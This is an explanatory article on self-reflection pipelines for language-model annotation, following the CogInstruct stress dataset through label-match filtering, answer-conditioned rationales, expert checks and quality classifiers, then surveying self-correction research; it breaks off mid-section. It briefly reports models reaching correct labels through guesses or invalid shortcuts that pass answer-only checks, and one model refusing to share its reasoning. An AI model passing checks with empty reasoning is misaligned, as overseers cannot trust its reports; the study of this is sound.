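# Self-reflection pipelines for annotations written by language models: revising rationales and filtering out bad labels

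## How the pipeline works, shown on one dataset from start to finish

Annotation means attaching labels to raw data, such as "stressed" or "non-stressed" to a social media post, so that a computer model can learn from the examples. People used to do almost all of it by hand, but researchers now often use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. The model that does the labeling is called the *annotator model*. It can also write a *rationale*, the reasoning that accompanies the label. Researchers then use the finished dataset to fine-tune a *student model*, which is usually smaller. *Fine-tuning* takes a model that already handles language in general and trains it further on examples of a single task.

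Annotator models make mistakes, and a student model trained on those mistakes tends to reproduce them. A self-reflection pipeline is one way to reduce these errors. Its builders compare the annotator model's labels with known answers and ask the model to re-examine and rewrite the items it got wrong, a step called *self-reflection*. Experts then judge a small sample of the results. The builders use these judgments to train a *quality classifier*, which predicts whether an annotation is acceptable, and use it to remove bad items from the rest of the dataset. CogInstruct, a dataset about psychological stress that Xin Wang and co-authors released in December 2024, went through all of these steps and is small enough to follow from start to finish.

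The CogInstruct team wanted a stress detector that explains its verdicts, so it needed rationales, which are expensive to get from people. A label takes one click, but the rationales in CogInstruct average about 75 words (assuming that the team's length figures count words). For the 5,295 posts in the starting pool, people who know psychology would have to write about 395,000 words. If each rationale took ten minutes, which is a guess, the writing would take nearly 900 hours, excluding checking. The team later paid psychology master's students $0.30 per sample just to score existing explanations. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as annotator model, could write all the rationales for a small fraction of the cost of expert writing.

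### The posts and their labels

The 5,295 posts came with labels that people had already made, called *gold labels* because they are treated as the right answers. Part of the pool came from WBSD, a collection of 3,098 posts from the Chinese site Weibo labelled by several psychology experts. The rest came from *Dreaddit* (2019), for which Turcan and McKeown cut long Reddit posts into five-sentence chunks and asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label each chunk "Stress", "Not Stress" or "Can't Tell". At least five workers judged each chunk. Turcan and McKeown discarded careless answers and the chunks that half or more of the workers could not decide on, which left 3,553 items labelled by majority vote.

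The majority was often narrow. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47. The workers agreed unanimously on 39% of the items, and on another 32% the majority was three in five or less. In one chunk that Turcan and McKeown print, the writer has a dog in hospital with diabetes, cannot pay the bill and faces eviction. Three of five workers called it stress. The instructions explain part of the split, since a chunk counted as stress only if its author was *expressing* stress and a negative attitude to it, not if the situation merely sounded stressful.

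This affects every later step, because such a pipeline counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the gold label. Some of the annotator model's errors on Dreaddit will be on posts where another five workers might have voted the other way. Better models do not remove the problem. *Mental-R1* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CogInstruct with four of the same authors, reports how several models performed on the Dreaddit test posts, using weighted F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. GPT-4o scored 71.4 and the newer GPT-5 only 72.9, while the paper's own much smaller model, trained on the labels, scored 80.6. Part of the gap probably comes from labelling conventions that a model can learn from the labels but has trouble guessing from a prompt.

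CogInstruct's pool probably contains only training posts. The team's training portions of the two sources hold 2,838 and 2,475 posts, a total of 5,313, which is 18 more than the pool. That is reassuring because rationales written for test posts would have spoiled the later comparison of models.

### A rationale in four parts

Researchers have known since 2022 that large models often answer better when the prompt asks them to write out intermediate steps first, a technique called *chain-of-thought prompting*. The model is usually free to choose the steps, but CogInstruct fixes them in advance, drawing on cognitive appraisal theory, a school of psychology associated with Richard Lazarus. In this theory, a person first evaluates what an event means for them, and that evaluation shapes their reaction, so the event does not produce stress directly. For example, two people due to give the same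 speech can feel differently about it because one sees it as a threat and the other as a chance to do well.

Each rationale in CogInstruct therefore has four parts:

- **Stimulus:** the event or object that set things off, or "N/A" if the post contains none.
- **Evaluation:** whether the stimulus is "beneficial", "harmful" or "irrelevant" to the person. A beneficial stimulus leads to positive feelings and a harmful one to negative feelings, while the person ignores an irrelevant one.
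- **Reaction:** the state and emotions that follow from the stimulus and the evaluation.
- **Stress state:** the verdict, "stressed" or "non-stressed".

Even when used only as a prompt, the template gave GPT-4o higher agreement with the gold labels than plain chain-of-thought did. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for an appraisal-based prompt on stress classification.

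CogInstruct's four-part template has no place for appraisal theory's second evaluation, in which the person asks whether they can cope. Yet the definition of stress that Turcan and McKeown gave their workers depends on whether someone feels sure they can handle a threatening situation. A rationale can therefore fill in all four parts and still omit the consideration that decided the gold label. In the 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues split evaluation into two steps, one of them for coping.

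### Three prompts and one post

GPT-4o received up to three prompts for each post. All three begin by giving the model the role of a psychology expert, and all repeat the description of the four parts. They differ in how much information they give the model.

The *first-attempt prompt* contains the post, the four-part template and a couple of worked examples. The model must infer whether the writer is stressed and explain step by step how the stress came about. The prompt does not define stress.

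The pipeline next compares the label at the end of the rationale with the gold label, and keeps the rationale if they match. This rule, the *label-match filter*, is easy to apply because a program only has to read the last part of the rationale. Wang and colleagues later built the same test into training. Their model received a reward of +1 (before weighting) for a matching label and −1 otherwise, with a smaller reward for filling in every step in the prescribed order. This method doesn't need written rationales to learn from, but nobody reads the steps the model writes.

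Posts that fail the filter go to the *self-reflection prompt*. It contains the post, the model's earlier reasoning, the statement "There exist some error in the steps", and a request to reflect on each step and write four new ones. The prompt doesn't include the gold label, but the label still helps the model, because only posts with a wrong verdict receive this prompt. The step is therefore easier than *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model reviews its work with no outside signal about whether its first answer was right.

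Posts that still end in the wrong label go to the *answer-reflection prompt*. This prompt contains the true stress state, a statement that the earlier reasoning is incorrect, and an instruction to write a correct four-part process "based on the real stress state". The result is an *answer-conditioned rationale*, meaning that the model writes its reasons after being given the true label.

The table below uses one of the team's sample posts as an example. The writer is thankful for a friend who listened when life was a mess, held them through panic attacks, talked them down from ledges, and is still around. The gold label is "non-stressed". The team published a rationale for this post by the finished student model, but none of GPT-4o's drafts. The two middle columns are therefore invented, and the last column uses a shortened version of the student's rationale in place of what GPT-4o would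 have written.

| Part | First attempt (invented) | After self-reflection (invented) | After answer-reflection (student's published rationale, as stand-in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Panic attacks and thoughts of jumping | Memories of panic attacks, and a friend's help | Thinking back to a friend's support in dark times |
| Evaluation | Harmful | Harmful, because the memories still hurt | Beneficial, because the support gave comfort and stability |
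| Reaction | Fear and despair | Gratitude mixed with distress | Thankful, feeling held and supported |
| Stress state | Stressed | Stressed | Non-stressed |

An error in this direction is realistic. On the Dreaddit test posts, GPT-4o with the same template identified about 88% of the stressed writers, but roughly a quarter of the people it flagged were not stressed according to the gold labels. Alarming words seem to make it more likely to choose "stressed".

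The last column shows the good outcome, but nothing in the procedure so far guarantees it. With the true label in its prompt, GPT-4o could have kept the panic attacks as the stimulus, "harmful" as the evaluation and distress as the reaction, and changed only the last line to "non-stressed". The rationale would still pass the label-match filter, even though its steps would contradict its final label.

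### The counts

The team gives a count for each stage, and the three counts do not add up.

| Stage | Is the gold label in the prompt? | Posts, as printed | Posts, if two digits changed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | No | 3,960 | 3,690 (69.7%) |
| Self-reflection | No, but the prompt states that there is an error | 210 | 210 (4.0%) |
| Answer-reflection | Yes | 1,395 | 1,395 (26.3%) |
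| Total | | 5,565 | 5,295 (100%) |

The printed counts sum to 5,565, which is 270 more than the 5,295 posts in the pool. The first count is probably a misprint of 3,690 with two neighbouring digits swapped, since 3,690 would make the sum exact. The team made at least one other misprint, giving the size of Dreaddit as 3,563 when its own three portions of the dataset add up to 3,553, the figure that Turcan and McKeown give.

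The error could also be elsewhere. The total could be wrong, but a pool of 5,565 would be larger than the two training portions combined, and the expert sample described below, 531 posts, is almost exactly a tenth of 5,295. The answer-reflection count could be 1,125 instead of 1,395, but that would take two wrong digits. One piece of evidence favours keeping 3,960. GPT-4o matched 75.6% of the gold labels on the Dreaddit test posts and 82.2% on the Weibo ones, or about 79% when weighted by the size of their training portions. A first count of 3,960 would mean 75% on the pool, which is closer to that figure than the 70% implied by 3,690. Wang and colleagues could have settled the count in 2026, but they do not cite CogInstruct, so it remains uncertain.

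The discrepancy makes little difference. If GPT-4o got 3,690 posts right at the first attempt, 1,605 went on to self-reflection, which corrected 13% of them. If it got 3,960 right, 1,335 went on and self-reflection corrected 16%. Both percentages are surprisingly low, because there are only two possible verdicts, and a program that always reversed the earlier one would have corrected every post. GPT-4o mostly rewrote its steps and reached the same verdict, perhaps because the prompt locates the error "in the steps" and does not mention the verdict.

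The other consequence is that answer-conditioned rationales make up a large part of the dataset before filtering, 26% on the more likely reading and 21% if the true count is 1,125. The model wrote these rationales to explain the official conclusion on posts where it had twice reached the opposite one.

### The expert check and the classifier

By this point every post had a rationale ending in its gold label, so a check on labels alone would have found no mismatches. The team asked experts to review 531 annotations. This *expert spot-check* is the first step in the pipeline where anyone reads the reasoning. The experts judged 388 annotations qualified and 143 (27%) unqualified. Since the labels already matched, the experts must have rejected those annotations because of the reasoning or because they disagreed with the gold label.

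For the post about the grateful friend, the rationale in the table's last column would presumably pass, and the version with contradictory steps should fail. But experts reviewed only about one in ten posts. For the rest, the team relied on a quality classifier, which it made by training RoBERTa on the experts' verdicts. RoBERTa is a language model from 2019, far smaller than GPT-4o, that researchers commonly use to sort text into categories. This filtering left 4,282 annotations, 81% of the pool, which make up the published CogInstruct.

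The experts rejected 27% of what they saw, while the filtering removed 19% of the whole. Those two figures put a rough floor under the *residual error rate*, the share of bad items among those that the filter keeps. Suppose that the expert sample was typical of the pool and that the 4,282 include the 388 annotations that the experts passed. Then the pool held about 0.269 × 5,295 ≈ 1,426 bad annotations. The filtering removed 1,013 annotations in all. Even if every one of those was bad, some 413 bad ones stayed in, and

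$$\frac{413}{4{,}282} \approx 9.6\%.$$

On these assumptions, about one item in ten in the dataset is bad at best. Each good annotation that the classifier removed by mistake means one more bad one was kept, so the real rate is likely higher.

Bad reasoning in the dataset reaches the student model quite directly. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, for three passes over the data. Write *x* for the instruction together with the post, and *S*, *E*, *R* and *A* for the four parts of the rationale, with *A* the stress state. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

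$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(A, S, E, R \mid x)$$

The student model learns to give high probability to the exact text of the annotation when it is given the post. That probability is a product over successive pieces of text, so the loss is a sum in which each piece counts the same, whether it belongs to the verdict or to the reasons. In CogInstruct, the stimulus, evaluation and reaction make up about five sixths of the average rationale's length. The label-match filter checked none of that text, so only the experts and the classifier could keep muddled evaluation steps out of the data the student learns to imitate. The student, named CogLLM, still matched more gold labels than GPT-4o on both test sets.

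### Missing details

The team does not report three things needed to repeat the work or to judge how far to trust the 4,282 annotations.

The most basic omission is the experts' rubric. "Qualified" could mean that the reasoning contains no contradiction, that a clinician would have written something similar, or only that it reads plausibly. The 27% would change depending on which definition the experts used. When the team later evaluated the student model's explanations, it defined its criteria (comprehension, depth, relevance and logic, each on a scale from 1 to 5), but it does not connect them to the earlier verdicts.

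The experts' agreement with one another is also unreported. Turcan and McKeown published their workers' agreement, a modest kappa of 0.47, along with the full instructions, so readers know to treat the Reddit labels with caution. Judging whether a piece of reasoning is good enough seems harder than judging whether a writer is stressed. If two experts would have disagreed on one annotation in five, the classifier learned partly from noise, and nobody outside the team can check whether that happened.

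A rule that accepted every annotation in the expert sample would be right 73% of the time, so a classifier accuracy of, say, 80% would be less impressive than it sounds. The share of bad annotations that the classifier catches would be a more useful figure. The classifier had only 143 examples of unqualified work from which to learn to catch them. Without that figure, readers can roughly estimate the minimum residual error rate but not the maximum. The team acknowledges that the classifier matters a great deal and that a more advanced one might improve the data, though it might need more human labelling. They hope to eventually do without people entirely, which would also remove the only step that measured the quality of the reasoning.

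### Forerunners

Almost none of the steps in CogInstruct were new in 2024. For ATOMIC-10x, a collection of commonsense statements published in 2021, West and colleagues had GPT-3 write the statements and trained a "critic" on human judgements to discard the poor ones. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, kept a model's rationales when they led to the right answer and otherwise asked for new ones with the answer as a hint. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from later that year, had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies using written principles, without gold labels for harmlessness. In mental health, according to Wang and colleagues, MentaLLaMA was made by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 on explanations generated by ChatGPT. In October 2024, two months before CogInstruct, *Interpretable Video based Stress Detection with Self-Refine Chain Reasoning* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2024)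 applied a self-refining chain of reasoning to detecting stress in video. Two members of that team also worked on CogInstruct.

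## Getting a first label with its reasons

Roughly 70% of CogInstruct's rationales came from the first-attempt prompt, and a better first prompt leaves fewer posts for the later steps to repair.

### Writing the prompt

An annotation prompt usually opens with a role. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) told each model it was an expert in the relevant field, then gave it the annotation guideline, the item and the answer format. In *Cognition Chain for Explainable Psychological Stress Detection on Social Media*, which introduced CogInstruct, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) assigned the role of a psychology expert. Neither team tested whether the role line changes anything.

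Label definitions probably matter more. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes the codebook, the written rules for applying each label, as the main way to control annotation quality. It cites work by Halterman and Keith in which giving a model the codebook text instead of just a label name materially changed how valid its measurements were. For example, Tseng and colleagues used a guideline that sorts sentences about US monetary policy into "dovish" (looser policy ahead), "hawkish" (tighter policy ahead) and "neutral". It counts a rising dollar as dovish and a falling dollar as hawkish, which a model might not infer from the label names.

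Boundary cases need their own rules. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had models sort the titles of US congressional bills by policy topic. The models often filed abortion bills under health, but the codebook puts them under civil rights, so the researchers added a note about this. Catch-all classes are also difficult. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of codebooks, "other" was the weakest class for both a Llama and a Gemma model. Both models used the same codebook and reference labels, so the cause may be the codebook or the labels rather than either model.

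Gunes and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with every combination of label descriptions, clarifying notes and worked examples in the prompt. Most of the improvement came with the first addition, and further additions sometimes lowered accuracy.

The order of the reasoning steps matters because a language model writes from left to right. With the same symbols as in CogInstruct's training loss, the probability of a whole annotation is

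$$p(S,E,R,A \mid x) = p(S \mid x)\; p(E \mid x,S)\; p(R \mid x,S,E)\; p(A \mid x,S,E,R).$$

The verdict comes last, so the other three parts can influence it. If the prompt asked for the verdict first, the model could only use the reasons to defend a choice it had already written down. Putting the verdict last doesn't guarantee that the other parts influence it, because the post is still part of *x* in the last factor and the model can reach its verdict from the post alone.

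Worked examples show the model what a good rationale looks like. Gunes and colleagues took their examples from outside the sample the models had to label, which keeps answers from leaking into the test.

The prompt should also fix the wording of the label so that a program can read it. Small models often fail to follow the required format. In *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), six models annotated how the steps in 800 model-written solutions depend on one another, and only Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always returned a readable result. Turning the Qwen3 models' thinking mode on or off changed the share of readable annotations by at most 2.5 percentage points. Readable annotations can still be wrong, and Qwen3-32B's matched the consensus of three stronger models only 41.9% of the time.

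An invented prompt for the Dreaddit posts could combine these parts as follows:

> You are a psychologist who labels social media posts. Label a post "stressed" only if the writer expresses stress and seems unsure of coping. If the writer looks back calmly on a hard time, label it "non-stressed". Work in this order: (1) name the event the writer is reacting to, or write "N/A"; (2) say whether it is harmful, beneficial or irrelevant to them; (3) say whether they seem able to cope; (4) describe their reaction; (5) on a new line, write only "stressed" or "non-stressed". [Two worked examples, one per label.]

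The rule about looking back is meant for posts like the one about the grateful friend. The third step adds the question about coping that CogInstruct's template lacks.

### A schema made for the task

Wang and colleagues compared their four-part schema with a direct prompt and with generic chain-of-thought, which only adds an instruction to think step by step. All three prompts included the same two posts as examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

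| Model | Dreaddit, direct | Dreaddit, generic | Dreaddit, four-part | WBSD, direct | WBSD, generic | WBSD, four-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.14 | 70.50 | 73.25 | 75.67 | 76.84 | 79.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 72.28 | 72.54 | 75.98 | 77.13 | 77.45 | 80.34 |
| GPT-4o | 73.21 | 73.42 | 75.59 | 78.86 | 79.04 | 82.18 |

Generic reasoning scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the direct prompt, and the schema added another 2.2 to 3.4 points. These gains are small. With GPT-4o, the schema's advantage over generic reasoning comes to about 8 of the 357 test posts in Dreaddit and 10 of the 316 in WBSD. The team averaged five runs but reports no significance test. The schema did better in all six comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single gap, although the comparisons aren't independent because the three models labelled the same posts.

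The direct prompt is a flawed baseline because it reserves "Yes" for posts that indicate very severe current stress, a stricter standard than that of the gold labels. The generic prompt is the fairer comparison because its question is only whether the writer is stressed.

The team also removed steps from the schema. The full-schema scores match GPT-4o's, so that is presumably the model they used.

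| Steps kept | Dreaddit | WBSD |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 75.59 | 82.18 |
| All but evaluation | 74.63 | 81.49 |
| All but reaction | 74.36 | 80.37 |
| Stimulus and stress state | 73.51 | 79.83 |
| Stress state only | 72.70 | 78.67 |

Accuracy fell as Wang and colleagues removed steps. Removing the reaction step lowered accuracy more than removing the evaluation step, which is a slight problem for a schema based on appraisal theory, but the difference is about one post on Dreaddit and three or four on WBSD. They did not test four steps unrelated to psychology, so some of the gain could come from having the model write more before it decides.

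Newer models show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared prompts on Dreaddit with five models, and an appraisal schema beat generic reasoning with all of them. The gain ranged from 0.1 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 11.9 for Mistral-123B, and GPT-5-mini went from 62.5% to 73.6%. A schema based on Schachter and Singer's two-factor theory, a rival to appraisal theory, did better still with every model, reaching 75.5% with GPT-5-mini. The two-factor theory treats emotion as bodily arousal plus the person's interpretation of it, so the prompt has the model estimate arousal from clues such as punctuation and capital letters before it interprets the situation.

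The schema has to suit the task, though. When the models identified several emotions per text in 11 languages, three of the five did worse with the two-factor schema than with generic reasoning. Part of GPT-5-mini's gain may also reflect a weak baseline. Its one printed output under the generic prompt, from the emotion task, contains a refusal to share step-by-step reasoning and a brief justification instead. The study includes no direct prompt and no significance tests, and no psychologist checked the rationales.

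### Generic reasoning on expert tasks

Generic reasoning prompts seem to do little for annotation in other fields too. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sprague and co-authors, which found that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems and can hurt performance elsewhere.

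In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on six expert-labelled datasets from finance, law and biomedicine. In 2025 they repeated the test on five of the datasets with more models. Every prompt contained a full annotation guideline. Besides chain-of-thought, they tried *self-consistency*, which samples five lines of reasoning and takes the majority label, and *Self-Refine*, in which the model drafts an annotation, reviews it and rewrites it. The table gives GPT-4o's average accuracy.

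| Method | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Chain-of-thought | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| Self-consistency | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Self-Refine | 69.0 | 66.4 |

Chain-of-thought and Self-Refine helped slightly in one study and hurt slightly in the other, so their average effect is probably close to zero. Their effects on individual datasets were larger. In the 2024 study, Self-Refine gained 4.1 points on clinical notes and lost 4.2 on contract clauses. In the 2025 study, chain-of-thought lowered average accuracy for all four models tested. It lowered accuracy in 15 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, including every pairing with either of the two legal datasets. Self-consistency gave GPT-4o its best average in both studies, but it tripled the cost in the 2024 study.

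Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did somewhat better. Over the five datasets, o3-mini averaged 72.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.9%, compared with an average of 70.4% for the best direct-prompt score on each dataset. Only 2 of the 20 comparisons with non-reasoning models were statistically significant. But with 200 items per dataset, the tests could easily miss a real improvement. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five-point lead on biomedical abstracts had a p-value of 0.11. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

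These findings are compatible with the stress results. Generic reasoning also helped little there, raising GPT-4o's score by only 0.2 points, and neither study by Tseng and colleagues tested a sequence of steps written for the task.

### What the label-match filter lets through

The label-match filter cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to the gold label or guessed it.

Suppose that a model labels 100 items with two possible labels. It reasons soundly on 60 and gets them all right. On the other 40 it guesses, and half the guesses are correct. The filter keeps 80 items, and 20 of those, a quarter, rest on guesses. More generally, let *s* be the share of items with sound reasoning and *g* the chance that a guess is correct. The share of kept items that rest on guesses is

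$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

With *k* equally likely labels, *g* is 1/*k*, so more classes make the filter stricter. The next table keeps *s* at 60% and uses label counts from some of the tasks above.

| Task | Labels | Items kept | Kept items that rest on guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| Monetary policy | 3 | 73% | 18% |
| Parts of a court decision | 7 | 66% | 9% |
| Relations in financial documents | 22 | 62% | 3% |

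These figures assume blind guessing, which often overstates how well the filter works. If nine items in ten have the same label and the model falls back on that label when unsure, *g* is 0.9. The filter then keeps 96% of the items, and 37.5% of those rest on guesses, no matter how many other labels exist. Surface clues such as alarming words have a similar effect. If a clue often points to the right label, the filter keeps more empty reasoning.

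The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for CogInstruct. A model that guesses at random between two labels is right as often as it is wrong. GPT-4o missed 25% to 30% of the posts on its first attempt, depending on which count is right, so correct guesses would account for 34% to 43% of the rationales that passed. That is probably too high, since some misses reflect debatable gold labels rather than guesses.

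Models can also reach correct answers by invalid shortcuts on tasks without a list of options. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for such cases in science and mathematics problems. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model estimated their size and tried nearby primes until a set worked, skipping the number theory that the problem was meant to test. Across the frontier models tested, such shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct. The rate was 2.2% on common problems and 37.4% on the very hard ones in Humanity's Last Exam. A pipeline that keeps items because their answers match may therefore collect its worst rationales on the hard ones.

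Those rates come from an automatic judge, which Ren and colleagues checked against experts' blind verdicts on 300 solutions. The judge and the experts agreed on about 75% of them. The judge missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found, and the published figures imply that the experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged to be clean. Its totals are more reliable than its verdicts on single solutions. *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of long real-world conversations, used a separate model to grade its labels and its reasoning, and likewise found that labels and reasoning fail "at very different rates".

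Errors in the gold labels make the filter worse in another way. Suppose 10% of the gold labels in the two-label example are wrong. Six of the 60 soundly reasoned items now fail, because sound reasoning leads to the true label, not the recorded one. The guesses match the gold labels as often as before. The filter keeps 74 items, 27% of them guesses, and rejects 26, nearly a quarter of them soundly reasoned. CogInstruct would then use its later prompts to have the model rewrite that sound reasoning.

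Even trained people can disagree a lot. In *CALICO* (2026), two expert coders labelled messages to AI companion chatbots and agreed on 67.4% of items for level of self-disclosure, but only 34.8% for intimacy. A filter that kept only annotations matching one coder's intimacy labels would reject almost two thirds of the other coder's annotations.

Disagreement between models can help find such items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models often disagreed. Running a second annotator model and sending people the items on which the two models disagree would be safer than asking the first model to rewrite them.

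### Testing a rationale with follow-up questions

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, proposed a stricter filter called CREST, which trains a model on its own rationales for multiple-choice questions. The model writes 16 rationales per question and gives an answer based on each. It then receives each rationale again with one follow-up question per answer option, asking whether that option is correct.

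For a question with *F* options, a rationale gets *z* = 1 if it leads to the right final answer, and a second score, *z̃*, for the number of follow-up questions that the model answers correctly with its help. CREST keeps the rationale if

$$z = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{z} \ge F - t,$$

where *t* is the number of follow-up mistakes allowed. At *t* = 0 the rationale must lead to a correct judgement of every option. At *t* = *F* the second condition has no effect, which leaves the ordinary label-match filter.

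Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on three sets of questions about logic, science and common sense. The extra condition improved accuracy over label matching alone for every pairing of model and question set, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, with less training data. Allowing two mistakes worked best on the science and common-sense questions. Allowing three, which excluded only rationales that failed every follow-up, worked best on the logic questions. Even the strictest setting, which kept just 42% of the common-sense rationales, beat having no follow-up test.

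A second round of training taught the models to prefer higher-scoring rationales to lower-scoring ones. Llama then scored 69.5% on the logic questions, up from 64.4% with label matching alone. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4o also rated the resulting rationales as more robust. But Llama scored 77.4% on the logic questions when Lee and colleagues trained it on the answers alone, and answer-only training beat the full method in four of the six cases. These results support using CREST to choose among rationales more than using it to get the most accurate labels.

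It would also need changes for a task like stress detection. With only two labels, asking whether "stressed" is correct and whether "non-stressed" is correct mostly repeats the original question. One adaptation, which Lee and colleagues did not test, is to remove the last line of each rationale, hide the post, and ask another model which verdict the remaining steps support. A rationale for the post about the grateful friend that lists panic attacks, harm and distress would then point to "stressed" and fail, even if the removed last line was "non-stressed".

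## Asking the model to find and fix its own mistakes

When an annotation fails a filter, the easiest response is to ask the model to try again. Researchers call this self-reflection, but they use the name for three different set-ups, and success with one is weak evidence that the others work.

| Set-up | Items that go back to the model | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic self-correction | All of them | None |
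| Flagged revision | Only those whose label differs from the gold label | The fact that the first answer was wrong |
| Checklist review | All of them, or all with a certain label | A list of errors that people found in similar annotations |

Each approach uses a *reviewing model*, which is often the annotator model with a new prompt but can be a different model. CogInstruct's self-reflection prompt is an example of flagged revision, while most experiments below test intrinsic self-correction.

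### Telling the model that it was wrong

Flagged revision needs a gold label for every item to identify which ones to send back to the model. It cannot lower the accuracy of the labels, because correctly labeled items are never sent back and a second label-match filter removes revisions that are still wrong.

Flagging a label as wrong tells the model more about the right one when there are fewer labels. With *k* labels, a random pick from the remaining *k* − 1 is right 1/(*k* − 1) of the time. That is about 5% for the 22 relations in financial documents, 17% for the seven parts of a court decision and 50% for the three monetary policy labels. It is 100% for the two stress labels, yet GPT-4o corrected only 13% to 16% of the posts it had got wrong.

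Other models also make poor use of being told that an answer is wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models which of their answers to four-option mathematics questions were incorrect. Guessing among the other three options would fix 33.3% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large fixed only about 17%, presumably because they often repeated the same wrong answer.

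The 210 recovered rationales in CogInstruct also warrant some suspicion. Flagging a verdict as wrong left only one other option, which gave away the true label, so these rationales are much like the ones GPT-4o wrote with the true label in its prompt.

### The break-even rule

Without a gold label for every item, a team has to send right and wrong annotations back together, and the model can spoil the right ones. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first pass, *c* the share of wrong items that revision fixes (the fix rate) and *r* the share of right items that it spoils (the spoil rate). Accuracy after revision is

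$$a' = a(1-r) + (1-a)\,c,$$

so the change in accuracy is *c*(1 − *a*) − *ra*. Revision helps only if

$$c\,(1-a) > r\,a, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{c}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

When 80% of the labels are right, there are four right labels for every wrong one, so self-correction raises accuracy only if the share of wrong labels the model fixes is more than four times the share of right labels it spoils.

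| First-pass accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix rate ÷ spoil rate must exceed | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures how often a model keeps its right answers and how often it corrects its wrong ones. Zhang (2026) applied the same measures to 29 open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, show how much the starting accuracy matters.

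| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Spoil rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models fixed the same share of their errors. The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as the larger one, but still improved a lot because it had few right answers to begin with. The larger model fixed 122 wrong answers and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones.

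Good annotator models are therefore hard to improve this way, and their remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three models on 500 mathematics problems each. GPT-3.5 solved 66% at the first attempt and then fixed 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek solved 94% and fixed 16.7%. By the break-even rule, GPT-3.5 gains accuracy as long as it spoils less than 14% of its right answers, but DeepSeek gains only if it spoils less than about 1%. DeepSeek's fix rate is uncertain because it made only about 30 errors, of which it fixed five.

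Unreadable answers can distort both rates. If a program cannot read the first answer but can read the second, it may count a fix even though the model gave the same answer both times. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these cases from real changes of answer and finds that format accounts for nearly all of the swing between gains and losses in its experiments. Anyone measuring *c* and *r* should therefore count unreadable answers separately.

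### Revising everything without an outside signal

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model reviews and rewrites its own output and can repeat the cycle for several rounds. Later that year Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning when nobody told them whether their first answer was right. In 2024 Kamoi and colleagues argued that the literature overstated the benefits of self-correction by using impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons. A recurring problem was that some successes had relied on gold labels, as CogInstruct's second prompt does.

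Later results depend heavily on the task. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged the effect of Self-Refine over several models, using about 100 questions per dataset. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on grade-school mathematics but only 1.1 on commonsense questions. The largest gain, 22.1 points, was on the science questions of GPQA. However, the baseline there was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's normal four-option questions, so some of the gain probably comes from correcting a faulty baseline.

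*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks by how easily a model can check its answer. The clearest case is SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false to make a logical formula true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only takes substituting the values. The other tasks in the table below are multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and from Humanity's Last Exam. The paper reports changes as shares of all items, which the table converts into fix and spoil rates, in percent.

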